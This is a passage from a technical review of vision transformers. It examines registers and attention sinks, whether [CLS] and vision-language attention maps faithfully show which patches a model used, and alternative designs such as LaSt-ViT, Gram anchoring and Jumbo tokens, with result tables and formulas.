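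Some of the models also had gates, which let a head reduce its own output without using a sink. The table gives average segmentation scores as percentages.

| Design | ADE20K, no registers | ADE20K, registers | VOC 2012, no registers | VOC 2012, registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 16.6 | 18.7 | 43.8 | 49.9 |
| One gate per head | 18.5 | 19.9 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| One gate per output entry | 18.6 | 20.0 | 48.0 | 52.2 |

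Registers helped less in models with gates, but they still helped. If their only benefit were to let attention heads do nothing, gates should have made them almost unnecessary. Registers must also help the patches in some other way, such as by keeping broadcast sinks out of the image.

### Where registers are in use

Among the leading vision models of 2025 and 2026, DINOv3 is the clearest example of one trained with registers. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) describes DINOv3's tokens as [CLS], registers and patches, all trained together from the start. Jiang and colleagues could find no public OpenCLIP model with trained registers in 2025.

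*DINOv3* reports that registers greatly improved feature maps, but that patch features still deteriorated during long training in models larger than ViT-Large. The developers added a separate training objective to prevent this.

Registers are also used in image generation. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that they are important for image quality. Hong and colleagues use test-time registers to supply image generators with global information.

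Other methods make use of the information registers lack. *YARD* (2026) is designed to stop multimodal models from describing things that aren't in the image. It contrasts the model's predictions from the original image with those from test-time registers, which serve as a deliberately degraded version because they keep the image's general meaning but lose fine detail. *OccamToken* (2026) uses a register's score as a threshold for discarding image tokens, so the number it keeps varies by image.

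## Do [CLS] attention maps show which patches the model used?

A [CLS] attention map colours each patch by how much attention [CLS] gives it, usually in the last layer. Researchers often use these maps to explain what a vision transformer based its output on. In the smaller DINOv2 models, the last layer builds its output largely from the patches on the map. In the largest ones, most of the image representation reaches [CLS] by routes the map doesn't show, so even a clean map of the object may explain little about the output.

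### The patch integration assumption

According to Lappe and Giese, the original DINO work made [CLS] attention maps popular because its maps clearly show which patches [CLS] attends to. Researchers still use them, and *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) describes the map as showing where [CLS] "looks".

This reading depends on what Lappe and Giese call the patch integration assumption. It holds that the image representation is a weighted average of the last layer's patch features, with the [CLS] attention as the weights. For one head, leaving out the output map, the state of [CLS] after the last attention step is

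$$z'_{\mathrm{CLS}}=\underbrace{\sum_{i\in\mathrm{patches}}a_iv_i}_{\text{patches}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\in\mathrm{registers}}a_jv_j}_{\text{registers}}+\underbrace{a_{\mathrm{CLS}}v_{\mathrm{CLS}}+z_{\mathrm{CLS}}}_{\text{earlier [CLS] state}}$$

The *a*'s are the attention weights of [CLS], and *z*<sub>CLS</sub> is the state that the residual connection carries forward. The map shows only the weights *a<sub>i</sub>* in the first sum. Suppose 30% of [CLS]'s attention goes to the patches and 60% to the registers. If the colours are scaled relative to the brightest patch, the map looks the same as it would if the patches received 95%.

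A last-layer map also shows the positions of the tokens that [CLS] attends to. Unlike rollout, it does not trace the tokens' content back to the source pixels. For example, a sky patch that is bright in the map may be a high-norm token that holds information about an adjacent aircraft.

### Patches and registers in four sizes of DINOv2

Lappe and Giese tested the assumption on the released DINOv2 models with registers, which range from 21 million parameters (Small) to 1.1 billion (Giant). They first measured how [CLS] divides its last-layer attention, averaged over heads, between patches and registers on COCO photographs. [CLS] attended mainly to patches in the Small and Base models, but more strongly to registers in Large and Giant. In Giant, the split varied widely between images, and for some images the patches received almost no attention.

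For the two smaller sizes, Parodi and colleagues report that registers received 17.9% of the last-layer [CLS] attention in Small and 25.6% in Base, where a single register took 23.5%. In DINOv3, registers received 29.1% in Small and 30.6% in Base.

These shares don't show how much the registers contribute, because a register may have a very short value vector. Lappe and Giese therefore set the last-layer attention to one kind of token to zero and recomputed the [CLS] output from the other kind. They compared the result with the full attention output using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* and *Y* be two tables of outputs with one row per image, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

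$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}XX^{\top})\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^{\top}YY^{\top})}}$$

The matrix *XX*<sup>⊤</sup> lists how similar each image is to every other, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. CKA is 1 if both sets of outputs arrange the images the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. For example, with two photographs of cats and two of dogs, CKA can be 1 if both the full and patch-only outputs separate cats from dogs, even if they use different directions. If the patch-only output instead separates bright photographs from dark ones, with a cat and a dog in each group, CKA is 0.

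In the Small and Base models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly. The match weakened with model size, and in Giant the register-only output matched the full output better than the patch-only output did. The pattern was the same on ImageNet images.

In a second test, Lappe and Giese trained a one-shot classifier on the full [CLS] output, using one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then tested it on patch-only or register-only outputs of new images. It performed poorly on the patch-only outputs of the Large and Giant models. They conclude that [CLS] doesn't extract the class information from the patches in the last layer of these models.

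The CKA result is the stronger evidence because a constant shift in the outputs doesn't affect CKA but can affect accuracy. The classifier was trained on outputs that included the registers' contribution. If part of that contribution is constant, removing it shifts the output for every test image and could lower accuracy even if the patches held all the class information. CKA can still change if the registers supply a fixed vector in amounts that vary between images, which is possible in Giant. A low score for the patches therefore shows that they don't determine the output, but it doesn't show that the registers supply detailed information about the image.

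Swapping registers between images could distinguish these explanations. Parodi and colleagues did this and found little change, but they tested only small and base models, where Lappe and Giese found the patches sufficient anyway.

Registers can still hold image-specific information that matters for other tasks. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) gave an image decoder the registers along with all the patches. When the decoder generated images from patches and registers predicted from those patches, its FID score (a distance between generated and real images) was 9.8% lower than with patches alone.

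### A clean map that misses the output

Lappe and Giese also examined one photograph in DINOv2-Giant. Without registers, the [CLS] attention map has bright artefacts, and with registers it looks clean. They combined the patch features using the weights in the clean map and compared the result with the full output, which included the registers. The cosine similarity was −0.0092, so the two vectors were almost at right angles. They say that not all images show such a large mismatch.

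A cosine near zero doesn't mean that the patches contributed almost nothing. If *p* is their contribution, *r* is the rest, and the full output is *p* + *r*, a negative cosine requires

$$p\cdot(p+r)=\lVert p\rVert^2+p\cdot r<0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\cdot r<-\lVert p\rVert^2$$

The rest of the output must therefore have cancelled everything the patches added along their own direction. Unlike CKA, this cosine doesn't subtract what the images have in common, so the cancelled part might be the same for every image and matter little for telling them apart.

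A cleaner attention map isn't necessarily more faithful either. Jiang and colleagues removed the artefacts from DINOv2-Large's map by moving the high norms to a test-time register. But the bright spots had correctly shown where [CLS] was attending. After the edit, much of that attention went to the register, which the map doesn't show because it isn't an image patch.

### The route through the residual connection

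Even without registers, [CLS] can pass through the last layer without using information from the patches, because the residual connection carries its earlier state forward. Attention weights don't show how much that earlier state contributes.

Lappe and Giese estimated this contribution in the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. They compared the lengths of two vectors: the one carried forward by the residual connection and the one added by the patches. Both were substantial in Small, Base and Large, but in Giant the carried-forward vector dominated.

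They also compared [CLS] after each layer with its final state. In the three smaller models, the similarity jumped at the last layer, so the last patch features changed [CLS] considerably. In Giant, [CLS] approached its final state gradually and was very similar to it one layer before the end. The last layer made only small corrections, and a map of that layer shows where those corrections came from.

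Vector lengths alone could mislead, since a long vector may be the same for every image. CKA again gives better evidence. By that measure, in the larger models, the patch contribution alone didn't reproduce how the full output arranges the images. The information in the earlier [CLS] state must still have come from patches, but in layers that the map doesn't cover.

Lappe and Giese suggest that models with more capacity than they need can form the image representation before the last layer and then store it in a few tokens. However, comparing DINOv2 models of different sizes doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the smaller models were distilled from Giant.

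### When patch features don't match their location

Even if [CLS] averages the patches, the attention map explains its output only if each patch token describes what is at its location. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested this without using attention. They applied each model's classifier to its patch tokens and compared the correct class's score on object patches with its score on background patches. For CLIP, the score was each patch's similarity to a caption naming the class.

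| Model | Images in which object patches score higher (%) |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4 |
| DINOv2-Large | 63.5 |
| DINOv2-Large with registers | 41.1 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 75.6 |
| DINOv2-Giant with registers | 96.8 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0 |

In DeiT-S and CLIP, background patches nearly always match the correct class better than object patches do. All the classifiers tested were accurate, so poor classification doesn't explain this. The object patches may still contain class information, since the classifier may not be the right tool for reading them. Schaffer and colleagues prove that even a toy one-layer transformer can implement the best possible classification rule with many different weights, some of which favour the object patches and others the background. We therefore can't tell from a correct prediction which kind of patch features produced it.

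By contrast, the giant model with registers has patch features that match their locations well but don't determine the [CLS] output in Lappe and Giese's test, so good patch features don't guarantee a faithful [CLS] map. The DINOv2 classifier in Schaffer and colleagues' test takes both [CLS] and the average of the patches as input, so a [CLS] map leaves out half of that input.

### The cost of removing the shortcuts

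Lappe and Giese advise building models without registers and without a [CLS] token in the hidden layers, so that the final representation must come from the patches. Developers would also need to stop the patches from storing global information. To do that, Lappe and Giese favour training each patch to resemble its neighbours, as Wang and colleagues did when they repaired DINOv2-Giant. That repair hardly affected ImageNet accuracy, but the model kept its [CLS] token, so the repair tested only part of the advice.

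Removing these tokens from a trained model can greatly reduce its performance. Parodi and colleagues set [CLS] to zero after every layer of DINOv2-Small without registers, and its segmentation score fell from 70.8 to 33.7. In the version with registers, the same change lowered the score by less than one point. But zeroing creates states the model never encounters in normal use. Zeroing the registers lowered the score from 71.3 to 61.7, whereas replacing them with registers from other images gave 71.2. The 37-point drop may therefore greatly overstate how much the patches depend on [CLS], and a model trained without the token could adapt.

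Training results suggest a smaller loss of accuracy. In Marouani and colleagues' DINOv2 experiments, ImageNet accuracy fell when [CLS] entered the network late, but a learned attention bias recovered most of the loss.

There is also some evidence that linking [CLS] more closely to selected patches can help. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* reports better results on 12 benchmarks when [CLS] integrates patch features selectively, which reduces the influence of background patches. Lappe and Giese propose a different design. They say researchers would need to compare equally complex models, with and without the shortcuts, to find out whether more faithful maps reduce performance.

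### Visual sinks in vision-language models

Vision-language models pass image tokens to a language model, and their attention maps usually show how much attention each image token receives from the words. These maps don't involve [CLS], but they raise the same problem.

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that some image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B attract strong attention regardless of which word is attending to them. For example, the attention maps for "knife" and "cup" highlight the same irrelevant spots. These tokens, called visual sinks, have massive activations in the same hidden-state entries as the start-of-text token, which is the language model's own attention sink. Masking the visual sinks did not significantly affect the model's answers.

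*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, from October 2026, looked for visual sinks in ten models, using questions about small objects in large photographs. The objects were marked with labelled boxes, so the researchers could check whether the most-attended image token lay on the right object. They found that a visual sink's key points in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. To remove a sink, they set its key's component along that direction to the median for the image and left the sink's value vector unchanged.

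The table shows the four models that had strong sinks and let tokens attend to the whole preceding text. The last column gives the share of answers that stayed the same.

| Model | Top token on the object, before (%) | Top token on the object, after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Same answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 47 | 73 | 73 | 99 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0 | 41 | 73 | 73 | 98 |
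| InternVL3.5-8B | 0 | 72 | 71 | 68 | 94 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0 | 16 | 50 | 50 | 97 |

The maps changed completely, but the answers hardly changed. The object received no more attention than before and ranked highest only because the sinks no longer outranked it. Nearly all the freed attention went back to the text sink. *VisiPruner* (2025) found the same in one example, where removing visual sinks that held 5.3% of the attention raised the text sinks' share by 5.1 percentage points.

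More attention to the object doesn't necessarily improve the answer either. Kang and colleagues reported gains on a range of tasks when they redistributed the sinks' attention over the image. In the 2026 study, a similar redistribution increased attention to the object by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B but left accuracy flat. The studies used different models and tasks, so the gains may depend on the model or the task.

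Removing sinks isn't always harmless. In Gemma-4, whose visual sinks have value vectors of ordinary size, the edit changed the outputs without clearing the attention map. In Qwen3-VL-2B, which has only weak sinks, the edit also affected other tokens and lowered accuracy from 68% to 61%.

### Uses that survive

An attention map records one set of attention weights exactly, so it is still useful for comparisons. It can show how attention shifts between layers, or whether an edit has moved a sink, if the comparison includes the share of attention going to registers and [CLS] as well as to the patches.

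Attention maps can also help locate objects, if someone checks them against labels. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended image token lay on the object in 80% of images at the best layer and in none at the layer with the strongest sinks. The 2026 study used maps to choose which part of the photograph to crop and show the model again in more detail. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the object 78% of the time using the raw map and 10% using the cleaned map. Deleting the brightest tokens is a poor substitute for cleaning the map, because in two of the three models with weak or no sinks, about 85% of those tokens were on the object.

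Even when a [CLS] attention map locates an object, the model may have relied little on the highlighted patches. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, cautions that raw attention shows only part of how information flows and isn't the same as a feature's importance. The model may also have used a patch that looks dark in the map, because that patch could have passed on its information in an earlier layer.

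Deletion tests measure more directly which patches a model relies on. They remove patches in ranked order, much as Erel and colleagues' masking experiment did. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, the last-layer [CLS] map of a ViT-Tiny scored 0.367, where lower is better. A random order scored 0.480, and rollout, which follows attention through all the layers, scored 0.221. The [CLS] map therefore contained some information about which patches mattered, but rollout identified them much better. Deletion has the same weakness as zeroing a register, so replacing patches with plausible content from other images would be a fairer test.

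## Why do global and patch features conflict?

Training a vision transformer to summarise whole images can make its patch tokens worse at describing their own parts of the image. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to a lack of storage for global information. Shi, Yu and Yang, in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, attribute it to the model using background patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image, and Marouani and colleagues attribute it to [CLS] and the patches sharing the same weights. A lack of storage can explain the high-norm tokens, but patch features keep some of their flaws after registers remove those tokens. The evidence for the other two explanations is only suggestive, and both could be partly right.

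### What a lack of storage can explain

According to Darcet and colleagues, the model overwrites redundant patch tokens to store global information. This directly harms only the overwritten tokens, about 2.4% of the patches in DINOv2-Giant. If these tokens were the main problem, adding registers should clearly improve segmentation. Darcet and colleagues found a 1.3-point gain in DINOv2-Large, but two later comparisons found no gain. *DINOv3* compared 7-billion-parameter models trained for 150,000 iterations, and Marouani and colleagues compared DINOv2 ViT-L models. Both comparisons also tested a learned attention bias.

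| Remedy | 7B model, ImageNet (%) | 7B model, ADE20K (mIoU) | ViT-L, ImageNet (%) | ViT-L, ADE20K (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 53.2 | 85.3 | 45.7 |
| Four registers | 86.6 | 53.0 | 85.3 | 45.6 |
| Attention bias | 86.5 | 52.7 | 85.4 | 46.2 |

Registers removed the 7B model's high-norm patches, yet the segmentation score hardly changed, so something else must limit most of the patch features.

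### Patch Score and Point-in-Box

Shi and colleagues measure how closely each patch resembles the model's summary of the image. The Patch Score of patch *i* is the cosine similarity between its final token and the final [CLS] token:

$$S_i=\frac{x_i\cdot x_{\mathrm{CLS}}}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_{\mathrm{CLS}}\rVert}$$

They also test ResNet, a convolutional network that combines neighbouring locations instead of using attention. ResNet has no [CLS] token, so they compare each location with the average over all locations.

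Point-in-Box is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box that annotators drew around the object. The test uses ImageNet validation images with a single annotated object.

| Model | High-norm tokens? | Point-in-Box (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, class labels | No | 68.4 |
| ViT, class labels | Yes | 42.7 |
| ViT with registers | No | 41.5 |
| ResNet, DINO | No | 71.1 |
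| ViT, DINO | No | 45.3 |
| ResNet, OpenCLIP | No | 53.9 |
| ViT, OpenCLIP | Yes | 39.8 |
| ViT, OpenCLIP with registers | No | 37.6 |

Registers remove the high norms without raising Point-in-Box, and the DINO model scores only 45.3 on this metric even though it has no high-norm tokens. Shi and colleagues conclude that high norms are a late symptom of a wider problem. The timing is consistent with their conclusion. Point-in-Box stayed at about 42% to 44% throughout the training of a ViT-B/16, even as accuracy rose, while high-norm tokens appeared in DINOv2 only after a third of training.

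However, these scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the image the boxes cover, because a patch chosen at random would land in the box as often as the box's average share of the image. If boxes covered about two-fifths of a typical image, a steady 42% would be close to chance and would not show that the model favoured the background. Shi and colleagues' distribution of Patch Scores is better evidence of a preference, because background patches dominated the highest scores and object patches clustered lower down.

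### Does the model use the background as a shortcut?

Shi and colleagues call their explanation "lazy aggregation". An image's label doesn't show where the object is, background patches are plentiful, and attention lets any patch collect information from any other. So, they argue, the easiest way to reduce the training loss is to spread information about the object into the background patches, where [CLS] can pick it up.

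In the first experiment, on a supervised ViT-B/16, masking the half of the input patches with the highest Patch Scores didn't reduce accuracy, and accuracy rose by up to 1.2 points at some masking levels. Masking the 70% with the lowest scores cut accuracy by up to 60 points. The pixels under the high-scoring patches evidently contribute little, so any class information in those tokens must have come from elsewhere.

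This doesn't show that the model needs background tokens to hold that information. Masking pixels leaves a blank patch in the sequence, which can still collect information from the object. Even if the model couldn't use the masked patches, it could use other background patches.

Next, Shi and colleagues trained a ViT-Base with patches 28 pixels wide instead of 16, which reduced the proportion of background tokens by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 44% to 52%, and accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. They present this as a test of coarse supervision, but both models were trained with the same labels. The larger patches also reduced the number of tokens in a 224-pixel image from 196 to 64. Each token therefore covered about three times the area, and either difference could have affected the score.

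The third experiment limited how far information could travel by using window attention, in which a patch attends only to others in its own small window. Some or all layers of a ViT-Small used windows of size 4.

| Layers with window attention | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Point-in-Box (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9 | 59.8 |

Long-range attention therefore contributes to the low scores. But limiting this attention makes it harder for patches to collect global information for any reason, including storage, so the result doesn't show that a shortcut is responsible.

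### Building the summary from selected patches

Shi and colleagues' remedy, LaSt-ViT (short for LazyStrike ViT), replaces the usual [CLS] output with an average of selected patch values. It treats each patch's final vector as a signal and selects patches as follows:

1. Smooth each vector by applying a Fourier transform along its entries, damping the high frequencies and transforming it back.
2. Score entry *j* of patch *i* by how little smoothing changed it, where *x̂* is the smoothed value and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero:

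$$S_{ij}=\frac{\hat x_{ij}}{\lvert \hat x_{ij}-x_{ij}\rvert+\varepsilon}$$

3. For each entry separately, take the *K* patches with the highest scores and average their original values.

An entry that smoothing reduces from 2.0 to 1.8 has a score of about 9, while one reduced from 2.0 to 1.0 has a score of about 1. Different entries of the summary can come from different patches. Shi and colleagues expect values to vary more smoothly along the vector in object patches than in background patches. But the order of a vector's entries has no natural meaning in an ordinary transformer, so any such pattern would have to develop during training with this pooling.

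LaSt-ViT raised Point-in-Box from 42.7% to 55.1% for a model trained with class labels, from 39.8% to 50.1% for CLIP, and from 44.5% to 69.7% for DINO. (The paper gives DINO's starting score as both 44.5 and 45.3.) It also removed the high norms. In zero-shot segmentation, which labels each patch by comparing it with text, CLIP ViT-B/16 improved from 49.0 to 75.0 on VOC and from 3.1 to 8.3 on ADE20K.

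Comparing pooling methods in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 helps identify the source of the gain. Max-pooling takes the largest value of each entry across all patches, without smoothing.

| Pooling | ImageNet accuracy (%) | VOC segmentation (mIoU) | COCO segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Max-pooling | 53.1 | 71.9 | 12.2 |
| LaSt-ViT, *K* = 1 | 53.5 | 72.7 | 13.5 |
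| LaSt-ViT, *K* = 49 | 55.8 | 75.8 | 18.5 |
| LaSt-ViT, *K* = 98 | 56.2 | 75.9 | 18.0 |
| All 196 patches | 55.3 | 13.5 | 4.8 |

Max-pooling brought 61 of the 65 points gained on VOC without the smoothing. Averaging all patches barely helped, so connecting the loss directly to the patches isn't enough. The gain on VOC comes mostly from taking each entry of the summary from only some of the patches. The smoothing score adds more on COCO and avoids max-pooling's loss of classification accuracy.

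### Is similarity to [CLS] a fair test of a patch?

A patch token can describe its location well without resembling a summary of the image. For instance, a good description of a wheel doesn't have to resemble a description of the whole car. Point-in-Box also uses only one patch per image, so it doesn't measure how good the others are.

LOST, which compares patches with one another, works far better with DINO's features than with DINOv2's, yet DINO's Point-in-Box is close to that of the other transformers. Adding registers more than doubled DeiT-III's LOST score on VOC 2007 but slightly lowered the Point-in-Box of Shi and colleagues' supervised ViT. These are different models, but the contrast suggests that patches can be consistent with one another while the patches most similar to [CLS] are still in the background.

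Most of LaSt-ViT's gains come from tests that also depend on the global vector. Zero-shot segmentation compares patches with text that was matched to the global vector during training, and LaSt-ViT's own object discovery method selects patches by Patch Score. The gains show that object patches now match the global vector better, but not that patches hold more local detail. A linear probe for depth or pixel content would test local detail more directly.

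Local detail isn't a single property either. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, separate two aspects of it:

- **Appearance:** how well a linear decoder can recover colour, edges and texture from a patch token.
- **Correspondence:** whether patches from an enlarged crop match patches from the right region of the full image.

iBOT, the patch objective in DINOv2, hides some patches and trains the model to predict a teacher network's output for them. DINO models in four sizes were trained with and without it. In the Small and Base models, iBOT lowered final-layer matching accuracy by 11.8 and 16.9 points but left appearance information largely intact. In the Large and Huge models, it raised matching accuracy by 3.3 and 4.0 points, but all six measures of appearance got worse in the final layer. iBOT improved segmentation at every size,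 so a model can score well on segmentation despite losing local detail.

### Different tokens, same weights

To look for the conflict inside the layers, Marouani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between [CLS] and the patches before and after each step, using 1,000 images. In DINOv2 ViT-L, attention makes [CLS] and the patches more alike, as expected when tokens exchange information. The LayerNorm before attention lowers their similarity again, to about zero or below. Similarity among the patches stays positive and changes little.

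LayerNorm can separate [CLS] from the patches with one set of weights because [CLS] and the patches have large values in different entries. Suppose that [CLS] is (4, 3, 0) and a patch is (4, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is 0.64. If the learned scale multiplies the first entry by 0.1, the similarity drops to 0.02. (This example leaves out the standardisation and the learned shift.) In the trained models, the separation is strongest in the earliest and last layers. [CLS] and the patches share fewer large entries as depth increases.

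Marouani and colleagues argue that this separation takes up capacity the model could use for better features. They therefore gave [CLS] and the patches separate weights in some parts of the network, but still let them attend to one another. Each token passes through only one set of weights, so the number of operations doesn't increase. The table shows DINOv2 ViT-L models with an attention bias. Segmentation and depth results are each averaged over three datasets.

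| Parts with separate weights | Extra parameters (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.4 | 64.5 | 1.232 |
| Normalisation, all layers | 0.05 | 85.1 | 65.6 | 1.178 |
| Normalisation, plus query, key and value maps in the first third | 8 | 85.2 | 66.6 | 1.165 |
| Normalisation, plus MLPs in the first third | 22 | 85.1 | 65.2 | 1.189 |

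Separate normalisation alone added 1.1 points in segmentation but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points. The best design added 2.1 points on average and 2.2 on both ADE20K and Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Model size can't explain these gains, because separate MLPs added far more parameters and did worse.

The location of the benefit is less clear. Separate query, key and value maps without separate normalisation gained only 0.2 points. That is surprising if the LayerNorm before attention is the bottleneck, because a separate linear map *W* can absorb a separate scale γ:

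$$W(\gamma\odot x)=\big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,x$$

Here ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and diag(γ) is a matrix with γ on its diagonal. In layers with separate maps, those maps could therefore have reproduced the effect of separate scales before attention. The benefit of separate normalisation may come from later layers, from the normalisation around the MLPs, or from making the separation easier to learn. The experiments also don't distinguish the effect of keeping the tokens apart from the effect of keeping the [CLS] loss from changing the weights that patches use.

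The gains persisted when the model had other ways of handling high norms. Separate weights raised the ADE20K score from 45.7 to 47.3 in the plain model and from 45.6 to 47.5 in the one with registers. Patches in a model with registers may hardly depend on what [CLS] contains. Parodi and colleagues found that setting [CLS] to zero greatly reduced the segmentation score of DINOv2-Base without registers but not with them, as it did in the Small model. If the same holds for Marouani and colleagues' ViT-L, separate weights must help for some reason other than protecting patches from the content of [CLS].

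The benefit also depends on the training method and model size. A supervised DeiT-III Base improved from 48.9 to 50.7 on VOC, but the Large version didn't benefit. Its segmentation score peaked midway through training and then fell sharply, which Marouani and colleagues attribute to having no loss on the patches.

### Patch features that deteriorate during training

DINOv2 and DINOv3 have a patch loss, but their patch features also deteriorate. *DINOv3* reports that ImageNet accuracy kept rising in both a ViT-g and the 7B model, while segmentation on VOC declined after about 200,000 iterations and, in the 7B model, fell below its early level. The patches gradually became more similar to [CLS], and any given patch resembled more and more irrelevant patches. This differs from the familiar problem of high-norm tokens, because registers kept the patch norms stable throughout.

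The developers' remedy, Gram anchoring, makes the similarities between patches match those in an earlier version of the model, called the Gram teacher. With *X<sub>S</sub>* and *X<sub>G</sub>* as the tables of patch vectors from the current model and the Gram teacher, each vector scaled to length 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Gram}}=\left\lVert X_SX_S^{\top}-X_GX_G^{\top}\right\rVert_F^2$$

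Each product is a Gram matrix, which lists the cosine similarity of every pair of patches in an image. The loss adds up the squared differences between the two matrices. If two patches have a similarity of 0.2 in the teacher and 0.7 in the current model, each of the pair's two entries in the matrix adds 0.25 to the loss. The patch vectors can still change, because rotating them all together leaves every similarity the same.

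Adding this loss after a million iterations improved performance on dense tasks within the next 10,000. The gains were larger when the teacher processed images at twice the resolution and its feature maps were shrunk to match the student's.

| Gram teacher | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K (mIoU) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| From iteration 200,000 | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
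| From iteration 200,000, double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |

A teacher from iteration 1,000,000 gave worse results because its patch features had already deteriorated. Gram anchoring shows that high ImageNet accuracy doesn't require poor patch features. But it acts directly on the similarities between patches, regardless of why they deteriorated, so its success doesn't favour any one explanation.

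It also preserves the teacher's faults. Weng and colleagues found that, in a ViT-B, a teacher trained with iBOT raised final-layer matching accuracy from 24.8% to 30.1%, while a teacher trained without iBOT raised it to 40.8%. In a ViT-L, the teacher trained without iBOT made appearance easier to recover but lowered matching accuracy.

The decline also occurs outside DINOv2 and its successor. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, found it in all 16 self-supervised methods they tested. DINO lost 4.0 points in segmentation even when they trained and tested it on the same dataset, so they rule out overfitting as the cause. Similar drops in performance can come from different changes in the features. In DINO, patches from different classes became harder to separate, while the patch vectors in MoCo v3, another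 self-supervised method, came to vary in fewer dimensions.

### Which observations separate the explanations?

A lack of storage best explains why a few tokens have high norms and hold class information, since both the high norms and the information move to registers when these are added. It doesn't easily explain why patch features deteriorate in DINO, which has no such tokens, or in DINOv3, which already has four registers. Four might be too few for such a large model, but the developers didn't test other numbers.

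Models with average pooling help separate the shortcut from the effect of shared weights, because they have no [CLS] token for patches to share weights with. In a supervised ViT-B/32, Shi and colleagues located objects in 15.3% of VOC 2007 images with average pooling, compared with 14.1% with attention pooling and 32.1% with LaSt-ViT. Shared weights therefore can't fully explain poor object location, although this measure depends on the global vector in the same way as Patch Score.

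The shortcut explanation doesn't obviously account for why separate normalisation improves dense tasks, since that change doesn't affect the labels, the number of background patches or the reach of attention.

Several other findings fit all three explanations. Plain background patches are convenient places to store information or create a shortcut, and shared weights could make it harder to keep their tokens distinct from [CLS]. Patches that grow more similar to [CLS] could be storing global information, serving as a shortcut or drifting because of the shared weights. Under any of the three explanations, window attention would reduce the mixing of global and local information.

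## How else can a model store and share global information?

Besides adding registers, developers can widen the [CLS] token, add it only in the last layers, let attention heads switch off, or pool the image into a shared vector that isn't a token. Widening [CLS] has brought the largest gains, mainly in small models. Removing attention sinks has improved the features much less, and in one experiment the model with the fewest sinks had the worst features. By contrast, VGGT-Ω, a model that reconstructs 3D scenes, uses registers as hubs to pass information between images.

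### A wider global token

Fuller and colleagues replace [CLS] with a Jumbo token that is *J* times as wide as a patch token. *J* is 3 in their ViT-Base and 6 in the smaller models. In ViT-Small, where a patch token has 384 entries, the Jumbo token has 2,304. Attention needs tokens of equal width, so each layer works in four steps:

1. Split the Jumbo token into *J* pieces, each as wide as a patch token.
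2. Apply ordinary attention to the pieces and the patches together. With 196 patches and *J* = 6, that makes 202 tokens.
3. Join the pieces into one wide vector again.
4. Pass this vector through its own wide MLP, while the patches go through the usual one.

After the last layer, the classifier reads the whole wide vector. The wide MLP takes little time because it processes a single token, and all layers share its weights to save memory.

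Fuller and colleagues compared this design with models that had 16 registers. They trained both on ImageNet to match the predictions of an existing DeiT-III Base model. Speed is measured in images per second on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

| Model (patch width) | Accuracy, registers (%) | Accuracy, Jumbo (%) | Speed, registers | Speed, Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano (128) | 61.0 | 74.6 | 25,500 | 31,300 |
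| Tiny (192) | 74.5 | 78.4 | 16,700 | 20,400 |
| Small (384) | 81.9 | 82.6 | 6,600 | 7,600 |
| Base (768) | 84.3 | 84.9 | 2,900 | 3,100 |

The gain shrinks from 13.6 points to 0.6 as the patch tokens get wider. In the Nano model, an ordinary [CLS] token has only 128 numbers to separate 1,000 classes, whereas the Jumbo token has 768. The gain is also larger when there are more classes. On ImageNet-21K, with 10,450 classes, accuracy rose from 41.5% to 44.6% in ViT-Small and from 45.7% to 47.0% in ViT-Base.

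The share of tokens that are global can't explain Jumbo's advantage over registers, although Fuller and colleagues motivate the design by the small share of capacity that one token in 197 provides. A model with [CLS] and 16 registers has 17 global tokens out of 213, or 8%, while Jumbo has six pieces out of 202, or 3%.

The classifier's input seems to matter more. When Fuller and colleagues removed the wide MLP from the ViT-Small model, it still reached 43.6% on ImageNet-21K, about two points more than the model with registers. The main remaining difference was that the classifier read all the global pieces instead of [CLS] alone. This also gave the classifier about 24 million weights instead of 4 million, which could account for part of the gain. Baxevanakis and colleagues gained almost nothing by giving a classifier DINOv2's registers, but DINOv2's training had never used the registers'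 final states.

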